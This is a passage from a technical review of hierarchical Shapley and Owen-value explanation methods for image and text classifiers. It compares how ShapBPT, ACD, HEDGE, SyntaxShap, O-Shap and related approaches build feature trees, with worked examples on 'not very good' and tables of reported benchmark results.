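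ShapBPT and the grid each received budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. The comparison also included LIME and, for models that supported them, several methods that use gradients or internal activations. The four scores were insertion, deletion, the best IoU at any threshold on the map, and the area under the curve of IoU over all thresholds.

Averaged over the experiments, the colour tree beat the grid on all four scores, and even with 100 runs it outperformed most of the other methods. With SwinViT it led on every score, while the other methods assigned a lot of importance to the background. With Yolo11s it beat the grid on most measures. With ResNet50, however, the grid was slightly ahead on insertion, and Grad-CAM came close to the colour tree on IoU.

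The insertion and deletion results are stronger evidence than the IoU results, because colour boundaries tend to match the outlines that people draw, whatever the model does. The hazelnut task also favours the colour tree, because a defect often differs in colour from the shell around it. The transformer results are more convincing, since the tree also improved the scores that depend on the model's output. Rashid and colleagues report statistically significant differences in every experiment, but the null hypothesis of their test is that all the methods, up to 14 of them, have the same average. Rejecting it does not show that the colour tree beat the grid.

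They also removed parts of the distance formula and repeated the explanations for 100 images, with ResNet50 and a budget of 100 runs.

| Distance | Change in area under the IoU curve | Change in maximum IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Without perimeter | −2.65% | −3.78% |
| Without colour | −12.61% | −24.40% |

They kept the area term throughout because the trees become unbalanced without it. Colour clearly contributes the most to finding the object's outline. Without it, the algorithm merges pixels by size and shape alone, and the resulting regions resemble an irregular grid. But they report no insertion or deletion scores for this experiment, so it does not show how much colour helps to find the regions that the network uses.

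### Objects from a segmentation model

Merging regions by colour works poorly for objects with several colours. A penguin's white belly may merge with the snow behind it before it merges with the penguin's black back. Segment Anything (SAM), a large image model that outlines objects and their parts, can avoid this problem. In its automatic mode, it covers an image with masks of many sizes, such as those for a person, the person's jacket and a pocket.

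These masks do not yet form a tree. Some pairs overlap without either mask containing the other, some pixels belong to no mask, and SAM does not record that the jacket is part of the person. The Owen value needs each group to divide into non-overlapping subgroups that together cover it. If two sibling groups share pixels, keeping one and hiding the other would require the shared pixels to be both visible and hidden.

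Rashid and colleagues outline a repair but leave it for future work. Software would paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel ends up in one region. It would then link adjacent regions and merge them step by step, by similarity or containment, until one region remained. The merging has to reassemble objects that the painting split. For example, a jacket painted over a person leaves a hole in the person's region. The resulting tree may also have nodes with more than two branches. The general Owen formula can handle these, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra branch. The tree would also need another rule, such as colour, to divide the smallest masks into single pixels.

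Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, build a hierarchy from SAM masks for a different purpose. Their method, DSEG-LIME, replaces the superpixels in LIME. It discards masks smaller than 500 pixels and measures how much of one mask lies inside another:

$$\text{overlap}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{|s_1\cap s_2|}{|s_2|}.$$

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, $s_1$ becomes a parent of $s_2$. The method then removes redundant links, takes the masks that have no parent and assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest one. LIME scores these segments as usual. If the user wants more detail, the method replaces the highest-scoring segments with their children and runs LIME again. Unlike Owen values on a tree, the children's scores don't have to add up to the parent's score.

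The main experiments use only the first level of the hierarchy. Knab and colleagues explained predictions by the image classifier EfficientNetB4 on 100 images, three of them synthetic, and compared SAM with four older segmentation algorithms tuned to produce similar numbers of segments. Each explanation highlighted at most three segments. The table gives their results for standard LIME, with SLIC and Watershed as examples of the older algorithms. The deletion check counts the images whose predicted class changes when the highlighted area is hidden, and the preservation check counts those that keep their predicted class when only that area is shown.

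| Segments | Deletion check (of 100) | Preservation check (of 100) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, first level | 72 | 77 | 28.5 |
| SAM, second level | 45 | 63 | 47.6 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 16.1 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 15.7 |

On the first level, SAM has a large advantage in the deletion check and almost none in the preservation check. This makes sense because hiding a whole guitar leaves nothing of it for the classifier to recognise, whereas hiding a few superpixels often leaves part of it visible. In a user study, 87 participants ranked SAM's segments first in 60% of cases.

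The second level did worse on both checks, and worse than plain SLIC on preservation. The hierarchy can still be informative in particular cases. When the classifier labelled a horse-zebra cross "zebra", the first level highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted the striped areas. But the evidence for DSEG-LIME mostly shows that whole objects make good units, and a flat list of objects would provide those too. Explain Any Concept, an earlier method that computes Shapley values for a flat set of SAM masks, did better than DSEG-LIME on both checks for ResNet, though it took about 327 seconds per image instead of 8 and needs access to the network's internals.

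SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, which left LIME nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the image into usable pieces. A colour tree would also avoid this failure, since it always extends down to single pixels.

### Phrases from a parser

In text, the natural counterpart of an object is a phrase. A constituency parser automatically divides a sentence into nested phrases, which form a tree of the required kind. For "not very good", it would plausibly join "very" with "good" first and then add "not".

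*LS-Tree* (2019) uses the nodes of such a parse as its word groups, on the grounds that people would not accept arbitrary combinations of words as meaningful. It gives each word a score so that the scores in each group add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that group. For the five groups of the example phrase, the best-fitting scores are about −2.06 for "not", −0.19 for "very" and 1.81 for "good". These add up to −0.44 for the whole phrase, but the model gives −2, a sign that the words interact.

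The parse can also come from people. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) describes work by Jin and colleagues that scores every node of the human-labelled grammatical trees in SST-2, a sentiment analysis dataset. This avoids parser errors, but few texts come with such labels. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) points out that this kind of constituency structure is "predefined", and instead organises interactions extracted from the model.

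*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it modifies. In "not very good", "not" and "very" modify "good", so "good" is on the first level and the other two are on the second. SyntaxShap tests a word with sets already formed on higher levels, and with all the higher words plus any selection of words from the same level. It then averages the changes in output.

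| Word | Contexts | Changes in output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | none | 2 | 2 |
| not | none; good; very good | −0.5, −3.5, −5 | −3 |
| very | none; good; not good | 0, 1, −0.5 | 0.17 |

The scores add up to −0.83, not −2, because SyntaxShap drops the requirement that scores add up to the total. "Good" gets the full 2 points for its effect in isolation, since the method never adds it to a set that contains "not". The sets also don't correspond to phrases. In a longer sentence, SyntaxShap will combine two words on the same level even if they belong to different clauses. The method uses grammar to select which contexts to test, but it does not produce a tree of groups.

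Amara and colleagues tested it on two language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Mistral 7B, with sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next words fell, where a smaller drop is better.

| Method | Mistral 7B, general statements / stories | GPT-2, general statements / stories |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 / 0.657 | 0.572 / 0.578 |
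| Hiding one word at a time | 0.760 / 0.705 | 0.257 / 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 / 0.723 | 0.283 / 0.284 |
| SHAP's Partition Explainer | 0.708 / 0.667 | 0.546 / 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 / 0.612 | 0.350 / 0.357 |

SyntaxShap came first on Mistral 7B. On GPT-2 it beat random scores and the Partition Explainer but lost to sampled Shapley values and to hiding one word at a time. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because the two methods that beat SyntaxShap on GPT-2 did worse than random scores on Mistral. Either they fail badly on this model or the test doesn't measure faithfulness well, and if the test is the problem, SyntaxShap's lead means little. Amara and colleagues also restrict the method to single English sentences with fairly simple grammar, because the parser makes more mistakes on other text.

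### Whether models group by objects and grammar

A model may not combine features the way people do. A classifier might recognise a fishing boat by the hull together with the water around it, and a language model might rely on pairs of words that don't belong to the same grammatical phrase. If so, a tree of objects or phrases is a poor description of how the model combines features, even if it describes the input well.

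Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, provide some direct evidence. They measure how strongly two features A and B interact when the rest of the input stays visible:

$$\frac{\lVert f(\text{all})-f(\text{without }A)-f(\text{without }B)+f(\text{without }A\text{ and }B)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(\text{all})\rVert_2}.$$

They applied this to pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, with GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words from the context on both sides. In both models, position mattered most. Tokens interacted more when close to each other and to the word the model had to predict.

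Grammar had a smaller effect. Among word pairs with the same positions, those separated by fewer grammatical links tended to interact more, and more clearly so in BERT than in GPT-2. Words in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", interacted more than average in BERT, but in GPT-2 they did so only at larger distances. The weak role of grammar in GPT-2 is consistent with SyntaxShap's poor results on that model, although SyntaxShap did best on Mistral 7B, which also predicts the next word.

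In tests on English, German and Turkish with a multilingual model, tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general, so natural units don't always interact strongly. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that hiding one piece of a word changes little because the model can predict it from the other pieces. Grouping word fragments may still make sense for a reader, but not because the fragments interact strongly.

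In vision transformers tested on 100 handwritten digits and 100 small photographs, pixels on an object's edge interacted more with nearby pixels of the object than with nearby background pixels. At larger distances this difference disappeared, and all interactions became weaker. Objects therefore have some influence on how these models combine pixels, but much of the pattern is that close pixels interact more than distant ones. This distance effect supports any tree that keeps neighbouring pixels together, including the grid.

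These are averages over many pairs, from models that are small by current standards, so object-based trees could still fit a particular model well. But the averages suggest that the fit needs checking in each case.

### What splitting can and cannot correct

ShapBPT addresses this objection by using the input only to propose groups and the model's outputs to determine which of them to split. If the network uses only the beak, the method can keep splitting the bird until it isolates the beak, and leave the rest of the image in large blocks. This is an improvement over LIME, which cannot refine a bad segmentation. However, this advantage depends on the first of the two splitting rules, since the rule in the pseudocode does not use the outputs.

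The answer works for locating important pixels, since with enough runs the map can follow any region, as it can on a grid. But it doesn't work for finding which features the model combines, because splitting only divides groups already in the tree.

Suppose an image has four patches. Patches a and b belong to a bird, c and d belong to the branch it sits on, and the hierarchy puts each pair in its own group. One model adds 1 to its output when a and c are both present, and another 1 when b and d are both present. A second model does the same for a with d and for b with c.

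| Visible patches | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one | 0 | 0 |
| a and b, or c and d | 0 | 0 |
| any three | 1 | 1 |
| all four | 2 | 2 |
| a and c, or b and d | 1 | 0 |
| a and d, or b and c | 0 | 1 |

The Owen value on this tree uses only the sets in the first four rows, where the two models agree exactly, so it gives every patch a score of ½ for both models. Those scores are correct, but they don't show which patches the model pairs, and more model runs on this tree would not help. A single run with only a and c visible would distinguish the two models, but the tree excludes this combination because it always shows or hides one of the two pairs as a whole.

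## The case for building the hierarchy from the model's responses

The two models in the last example pair the patches differently, so no tree that depends only on the photograph can describe both. The obvious remedy is to compute the tree from the model's outputs. Researchers who favour this approach accept that two models may need different trees for the same input, because they want an explanation to show the groups each model uses, even if a person would never have chosen them.

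*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) compares how BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, classify a positive movie review containing the words "not a bad". BERT correctly classified the review as positive, and in its tree "not a bad" stands out as a group after the first split. The LSTM missed the connection between "not" and "bad" and classified the review as negative. A parser would give both models the same tree, so the tree would not show this difference between them.

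*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* compares trees extracted from several networks with a parser's trees, scoring the match by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. BERT trained on movie reviews scored 17.67, compared with 16.32 for random trees and 47.35 for a trivial rule that always splits off the first word. BERT trained to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English scored 36.06, so the match seems to depend on the task. These figures support the case against parse trees only if the extracted trees are accurate. The paper's estimates were less stable for BERT than for the other networks, and a tree built from noise would also resemble a random one.

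### How ACD scores a group

An early method of this kind is agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from Singh and colleagues. It can score any group of features, and it uses the scores to build larger groups.

For a given group, ACD splits the activations of every layer into the group's part β and the rest γ, which always add up to the actual activations. At the input, β contains the group's features and γ contains everything else. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the bias. ACD multiplies both parts by the weights, which gives p = Wβ and q = Wγ, and divides the bias in proportion to their sizes. The new parts, marked with a prime, are

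$$\beta' = p+\frac{|p|}{|p|+|q|}\,b,\qquad \gamma' = q+\frac{|q|}{|p|+|q|}\,b.$$

Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ACD applies it to the group's part alone and assigns whatever remains to γ:

$$\beta'=\text{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma'=\text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\text{ReLU}(\beta).$$

Suppose the group's inputs add 3 to a neuron, the other inputs subtract 2, and the bias is 1, so the neuron's value is 2. The group gets three fifths of the bias, which makes its part β = 3.6 and the remaining part γ = −1.6. The ReLU changes neither. If the other inputs subtract 9 instead, the neuron's value is −5 and the ReLU sets it to 0. The group then gets a quarter of the bias, so β = 3.25 and γ = −8.25 before the ReLU. The ReLU leaves β unchanged and raises γ to −3.25, so the two sum to 0. A group can therefore get credit through a neuron even when the other inputs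 cause that neuron to output 0. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure what the group contributes by itself.

The group's score is the value of β at the last layer, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Computing it takes about as much computation as one run of the model, but requires access to the network's internals. The tree-building procedure doesn't need that access. Singh and colleagues point out that the procedure works with any score for groups, including one from masking.

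### Growing groups from their neighbours

ACD first scores each feature on its own and queues the features from highest score to lowest. It takes the groups at or near the top of the queue, which at first are single features, and adds them to the tree. It then extends each group by one adjacent word or pixel to form new candidates, and queues each candidate by the difference between its score and the original group's. With text, the procedure stops when it has selected every word. With images, it stops after a set number of rounds and merges the remaining patches one by one.

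In a 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues describe this difference as one between the combined group and "the original groups", which suggests that they also subtract the added feature's score. Without that subtraction, a word with a high score on its own moves up the queue even if it doesn't interact with its neighbour.

If we use the outputs for "not very good" as scores, the procedure starts from "good", which scores 2. It then adds its only neighbour, "very", which raises the score to 3, and adds "not" last. But ACD builds a separate tree for each class. For the negative class, all the signs flip, so the procedure starts from "not" and adds "very" before "good".

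Singh and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a hockey player that an image network labelled "puck". Several patches grew separately, including one on the puck and another on the player's skates. The network could distinguish "puck" from the other likely labels only once these two patches had merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for a puck, which is reasonable for its training images but could cause errors elsewhere. A tree of objects would probably keep the player and the puck apart until near the root, which would make the connection hard to see.

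In another example, an LSTM wrongly classified a review as positive. ACD found two long phrases that the LSTM had scored correctly, "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a phrase saying the film did not rise above the ordinary as negative. When the two phrases were merged, their combined score was positive, so the error came from how the LSTM combined them, which scores for individual words would not have revealed.

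These are selected examples, although Singh and colleagues also ran a small user study and checked that the trees stay similar when an attacker alters the image. They tested ACD on an LSTM and convolutional image networks, but not on transformers. Later researchers tried it on BERT, a transformer, with poor results. In one such test, Jin, Wei and colleagues found that ACD's phrase scores correlated only weakly (0.37) with human ratings (*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, 2019).

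### What a group's score should measure

Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to the score itself and propose two requirements for it. The first is non-additivity, which lets a phrase's score differ from the sum of its words' scores. Without it, there would be no interaction to display. The second is context independence, which requires a phrase's score to stay the same when the words around it change.

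Context independence matters because an interaction compares a combined phrase with its parts. If the score of one part already includes the effect of the other, the comparison is wrong. A common method scores a phrase by hiding it and recording the change in output. In "not very good", this gives −5 for "not" (from 3 to −2), −1.5 for "very good" (from −0.5 to −2) and −2 for the whole phrase. The interaction would be −2 + 5 + 1.5 = 4.5, as if "not" and "very good" reinforced each other. If each part is scored by its output in isolation, the interaction is −2 − 3 + 0.5 = −4.5.

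ACD violates this requirement because of how it treats the bias. In the neuron example, the group's part fell from 3.6 to 3.25 even though only the other inputs had changed.

Jin and colleagues' alternative, sampling and occlusion (SOC), averages over many contexts. A language model fills in K plausible versions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ of the words around a phrase p. For each version, SOC runs the model once with the phrase and once with padding (meaningless filler tokens) in its place:

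$$\phi(p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(p,c_k)-f(\text{padding},c_k)\bigr].$$

Jin and colleagues replaced ten words around each phrase and drew 20 samples. This takes 40 model runs per phrase, or 1,560 for the 39 groups in a tree over 20 words. They also proposed a variant, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), which averages in the same way at each activation function inside the network.

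They compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the phrases in SST-2. The table gives the correlations.

| Score | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the phrase | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Showing only the phrase | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
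| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT, but the two requirements explain less of this lead than one might expect. GradSHAP, which combines gradients with Shapley values, matches SCD on phrases for BERT even though it is additive. The masking function v(S), which shows the model only the phrase, satisfies both requirements but does much worse. BERT probably responds erratically to isolated fragments, so much of SOC's advantage may come from realistic surrounding text. The correlations also measure agreement with people and with another model rather than faithfulness.

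A more basic objection is that a score that ignores context describes how the model treats a phrase on average, while the explanation concerns one prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their scores as global explanations that become useful for a single prediction once a hierarchy organises them. But if the model treats "very" unusually in one sentence, averaging over other contexts will hide that.

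They also leave open where the tree should come from. For SST-2, they used the dataset's parse trees. For TACRED, a dataset about relations such as family ties, they combined their scores with ACD's clustering. On one sentence, this combination identified "a sister" together with the marker for a person as the pattern the LSTM used to recognise siblings.

### Merging upwards with Shapley values

*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* builds the tree from interactions averaged over many contexts from the same sentence. For a group S, it computes

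$$B(S)=\phi([S])-\sum_{a\in S}\phi(a).$$

Here φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the group when its words always appear together, and φ(a) is the Shapley value of word a when the rest of the group stays hidden. The interaction between two neighbouring groups A and C is then

$$I_{AC}=B(A\cup C)-B(A)-B(C).$$

Choosing the pair with the largest interaction would favour words that interact strongly with everything. The method therefore divides by the other effects of the two groups, where L is the neighbour to the left of A and R the neighbour to the right of C:

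$$r(A,C)=\frac{|I_{AC}|}{|I_{AC}|+|I_{LA}|+|I_{CR}|+|\phi_A|+|\phi_C|}.$$

The method merges the neighbouring pair with the highest ratio, recomputes the ratios and repeats until one group is left. It estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the words, and the paper's results were stable only with at least 1,000 samples. BERT needed more samples than the other networks, so the method requires a lot of computation for long texts.

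### Cutting downwards: HEDGE

Chen and colleagues' method, HEDGE, builds the tree in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and cuts it where the words on either side interact least. It then compares every possible cut in the resulting pieces, makes the one with the lowest interaction, and repeats this until only single words remain.

To measure the interaction between two pieces A and C, HEDGE averages

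$$v(S\cup A\cup C)-v(S\cup A)-v(S\cup C)+v(S)$$

over different sets S of surrounding pieces, where v is the probability of the predicted class. The number of sets doubles with each piece, so HEDGE considers only two neighbouring pieces. That leaves four sets and at most 16 model runs for each possible cut.

Chen and colleagues also tried merging upwards and report that it worked less well. Their example is "a waste of good performance", which an LSTM classified as negative. Cutting downwards isolated "waste of good" halfway through the tree, while merging upwards connected "waste" with "good" only at the top. They argue that the estimates have the largest errors at the lowest level because it has the most pieces, and that early mistakes carry over into every later merge. This is plausible, but cutting has a similar weakness, since a bad first cut separates two words permanently.

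HEDGE also beat six or seven alternatives, depending on the model, in a test that deletes the most important words and measures the fall in the predicted probability. With BERT on IMDB movie reviews, deleting the top 20% of words lowered the probability by 0.411 on average, against 0.355 for sampled Shapley values. But this test doesn't evaluate the tree, because HEDGE scores each word by giving the model only that word, so the ranking would be the same with any tree.

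Chen and colleagues' cohesion score is a better test of the groups. It scatters the words of the most important phrase across the sentence and measures how much the predicted probability falls. On SST-2 with an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 and ACD 0.015. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* later reported higher scores for its own trees than for HEDGE on five networks, including 0.036 against 0.004 on an LSTM and 0.037 against 0.033 on BERT. However, Chen and colleagues had reported 0.124 for HEDGE on BERT with the same dataset. This large gap suggests that the score depends heavily on how the model is trained or the method is implemented. Scattering a long phrase also damages the sentence more than scattering a short one, whether or not the model treats the phrase as a unit.

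The clearest comparison, in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, used 2,048 artificial models with known groups of inputs. Each model has 11 inputs that are either on or off. In half of the models, all the inputs in a group must be on (AND), and in the other half, one input from each group is enough (OR). The table shows the percentage of the true groups that each method recovered.

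| Method | AND groups | OR groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.60 | 98.94 |
| Merging by SHAP interaction value | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Merging by its absolute value | 61.27 | 61.22 |
| HEDGE | 99.80 | 0.00 |

HEDGE fails completely on OR groups because it uses signed interactions. If either of two inputs is enough, v is 1 for each alone and for both together, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is lowest, which is inside the group. In text, this could separate two words that give the model the same evidence, such as "dull" and "boring". HEDGE would then not show the specific way the model combines them, though one could argue that interchangeable words don't belong together. Interaction trees avoid the problem by using the size of the interaction. However, the results for SHAP's absolute values show that ignoring the sign is not enough without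 a good way to compare pairs.

### Whether the words in a group must be neighbours

ACD, interaction trees and HEDGE all follow the contiguity rule, which allows only neighbouring words or regions to form a group. Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) that this rule may prevent a tree from reflecting the model. A transformer relates all the words of a text to each other in parallel, so nothing in its design makes it combine neighbours first. Many tasks also depend on distant words. In one of their examples, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the decisive words are "available" in one sentence and "has a" in the other. The contiguity rule allows these words to be in the same group only if the group also includes everything between them.

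The outputs for "not very good" show how much the rule can matter. The following calculation uses two rules that are simpler than any of the published methods. One merges the pair with the strongest interaction and the other cuts where the interaction is weakest, both ignoring the interaction's sign.

| Pair | Interaction inside the pair | Interaction between the pair and the third word |
|---|---|---|
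| very good | 1 | −4.5 |
| not very | 0 | −3.5 |
| not good | −3 | −0.5 |

If only neighbouring words can form a group, merging upwards joins "very" with "good" because 1 is larger than 0, while cutting downwards separates "good" from "not very" because 3.5 is smaller than 4.5. Without that restriction, both procedures keep "not" with "good" and leave "very" apart, so the same eight outputs can produce all three possible trees.

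The two numbers in each row add up to −3.5, the difference between the output for the whole phrase (−2) and the sum of the outputs for the single words (1.5). If both numbers in every row had the same sign, merging the strongest pair first would always leave the weakest interaction for the last step, so merging and cutting would agree. They disagree here because "very" strengthens "good" while "not" reverses the result.

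The result of merging neighbours also depends on the context. With the third word visible, the interaction is −0.5 between "very" and "good" and −1.5 between "not" and "very", so merging would now start with "not very". The ratio r from the interaction trees, which averages over both contexts, also favours "not very" (0.21 against 0.17). For someone who wants the strongest interaction in the smallest possible group, "not good" is the better choice in either context. The other two trees are easier to read but show the negation only at the top.

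Ju and colleagues' method merges upwards and considers every pair of groups. It measures how much the attribution of each group changes when the other disappears:

$$\phi_{ij}=\bigl|\text{attr}(c_i)-\text{attr}^{-c_j}(c_i)\bigr|+\bigl|\text{attr}(c_j)-\text{attr}^{-c_i}(c_j)\bigr|.$$

The superscript marks the missing group. The attribution can come from any method. If it is the change in output when a group is removed, $\phi_{ij}$ is twice the size of the interaction between the two groups when all other words are visible.

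They tested the method with BERT on SST-2 and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one above. They deleted the highest-scoring words or replaced them with padding. The table gives the average fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, over eight variants of this test.

| Method | Average fall |
|---|---|
| ACD | 47.9 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 |
| LIME | 56.2 |
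| Ju and colleagues | 62.8 |

The difference between Ju and colleagues' method and HEDGE could have many causes besides contiguity, so they also ran their own method with the contiguity rule and with random merges. The version without the rule did best on both datasets, whatever share of the words they replaced. The version with the rule still clearly beat the methods that score single words, so most of the benefit may come from grouping words, with or without the rule. Random merges helped slightly on the short SST-2 sentences and did not help on MNLI.

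This comparison is good evidence that the rule makes explanations of BERT worse, but the test suits the method. The method's score is based on how much the output falls when a group is removed, which is close to what the test measures. Searching all pairs also gives the method more chances to find groups that do well on the test than searching only neighbours would.

There is also evidence that little is lost by merging only neighbouring words. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* checks how often a non-adjacent pair of words has a higher ratio than the pair the method chose. On SST-2, this happened in 0% to 3% of cases for BERT during the first five merges, and in up to 19% of cases for an LSTM. But the formula for distant pairs has four interactions with neighbours in the denominator instead of two. A distant pair therefore gets a lower ratio than an adjacent pair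 with equally strong effects, which biases the check in favour of contiguity. SST-2 also consists of single sentences, where distant connections probably matter less than in MNLI.

The practical argument for letting only neighbours merge is that it takes fewer model runs. Even with the simplest attribution and no repeated runs, Ju and colleagues' method takes almost 400 runs for a 20-word sentence, compared with fewer than 80 if only neighbours can merge. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so methods for images have to restrict the candidate groups in some way, whatever the model does.

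### Merging regions with similar scores: O-Shap

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) restricts the candidates by first dividing the image into regions with Canny edge detection, a standard algorithm that finds sharp changes in brightness. It then uses the model to build the tree. It runs the model on each region with everything else hidden, merges adjacent regions whose outputs are similar, and repeats this until the whole image is one region, usually after four or five levels. Finally, it computes Owen values on the tree.

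The quantity to minimise at each level is

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{merged}} |v(G_i)-v(G_j)|,$$

where the sum covers adjacent regions that end up together. This formula can't be the complete rule, since its minimum is zero when nothing merges. An implementation also needs a threshold or a target number of regions.

O-Shap merges patches with similar outputs, but such patches don't necessarily interact. In the example with the bird and the branch, each patch on its own gives an output of 0 in both models, so every pair looks equally good to merge and O-Shap could not discover which patches each model combines. In "not very good", the outputs of "not" and "very" differ by 0.5 and those of "very" and "good" by 2, so O-Shap would merge "not" with "very", the only pair with no interaction. The method is suited instead to grouping regions that deserve similar credit. ShapBPT also assumes that the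 regions it merges deserve similar credit, but it relies on colour, while O-Shap checks the assumption against the model.

Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods using ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50. The table shows three of the seven methods. The first row gives the average IoU with the object's outline, the second gives the match with a box around the object, and the third gives the share of total attribution that falls on the object.

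| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
| Bounding box | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |
| Attribution on the object | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap leads substantially on IoU, but it scores worse than both SHAP and h-Shap on the bounding-box measure and is only negligibly ahead of SHAP in the third row. All three measures compare the map with an object that people marked. Starting from edges helps a method match that object, since an object's outline is usually an edge. The main comparison includes no insertion or deletion scores. It also omits the versions of SHAP that use a grid or colour-based superpixels, which appear in a separate set of example images, so its scores don't measure how much O-Shap gains from using the model's responses.

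Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that their tree is consistent. They require that if the model assigns a region to a class, it assigns every larger region containing that region to the same class. If a patch with a dog's face counts as "dog", the larger group containing it should too. A grid can violate this requirement because the next larger rectangle may add a lot of distracting background.

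The proof that O-Shap satisfies it rests on the step

$$v(G)=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}v(G_t),$$

which sets the output for a merged region equal to the average of the outputs for its m parts. If the parts all have similar, high outputs, so does the whole. But a network need not behave this way. The step is false even for a model that simply adds up the contributions of its parts, where two regions worth 0.3 each would give 0.6 together. And it rules out any special effect of a combination, because the outputs of the parts completely determine the output of the whole. For "not" and "good", the average would be 0.75, whereas the model gives −1.5. The proof also needs every merge to join regions with similar outputs, which becomes doubtful near the root, where the object eventually has to merge with the background.

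The requirement is questionable for a method meant to follow the model. "Good" alone is positive, and "not very good" is negative. Every tree for this phrase has "good" at the bottom and the whole phrase at the top, so no tree can satisfy the requirement.

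## The case against a single tree

Grids, colour trees, parsers and merging procedures produce different groups, but they all arrange the groups in one tree, which cannot include two groups that partly overlap. A model, however, can combine inputs in overlapping groups. In "terrible food and service", "terrible" describes both nouns, so a sentiment model may combine it with "food" and, separately, with "service". A tree can include only one of these pairs as a group.

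A single tree is a severe restriction if many features interact in pairs. Twenty words form 190 pairs, but a tree can include at most ten of them, because no two pairs in a tree can share a word. Allowing pairs of non-adjacent words gives a method more pairs to choose from but doesn't raise this limit.

### Three functions of three features

Whether a tree fits depends on the function the model computes. The table covers three features, where $x_i$ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if hidden. For each tree, it lists the interaction inside the pair that merges first, then the interaction between that pair and the remaining feature.

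| Function | 1 and 2 merge first | 1 and 3 merge first | 2 and 3 merge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_3$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the first function no inputs interact, so every tree fits equally well. A tree-building procedure will still return one of the three trees, but the shape of that tree carries no information about the model.

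The second function has a clear best tree. Features 1 and 2 are the only pair that interacts in isolation, and separating feature 3 from them cuts the weakest link. Merging upwards and cutting downwards therefore both put features 1 and 2 together, although the two methods disagreed about "not very good". They also agree when the remaining feature stays visible, because the interaction is then 2 between features 1 and 2 and 1 for each of the other pairs.

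In the third function, two trees tie, and each separates a pair of features that interact. Any rule that uses only the model's outputs must rate these trees equally, because swapping features 1 and 3 turns one tree into the other but leaves the function unchanged. The only tree the swap leaves unchanged joins 1 with 3, which don't interact. "Terrible food and service" is roughly a case of this function, with "terrible" as feature 2. A parser would probably join "food" with "service" first, separating "terrible" from both of the words it interacts with.

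The same reasoning works for any number of features. If every set of features with its own term in the function must be a group in the tree, such a tree exists exactly when no two of these sets partly overlap. The tree is unique only if the sets include all n − 2 groups between the single features and the whole input. For three features, that means one pair. The first function has no pair with its own term, the second has one, and the third has two that overlap.

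Only some models and inputs therefore have a single best tree. Exact ties will be rare in a real network, but near ties have much the same effect, because small errors in the estimated interactions then determine which tree the procedure returns.

### Searching for the sets directly

If the important sets overlap, a method can look for them directly and not force them into a tree. The difficulty is their number, since 100 features have about 79 million sets of up to five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them one by one. They write the masking function as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set T:

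$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

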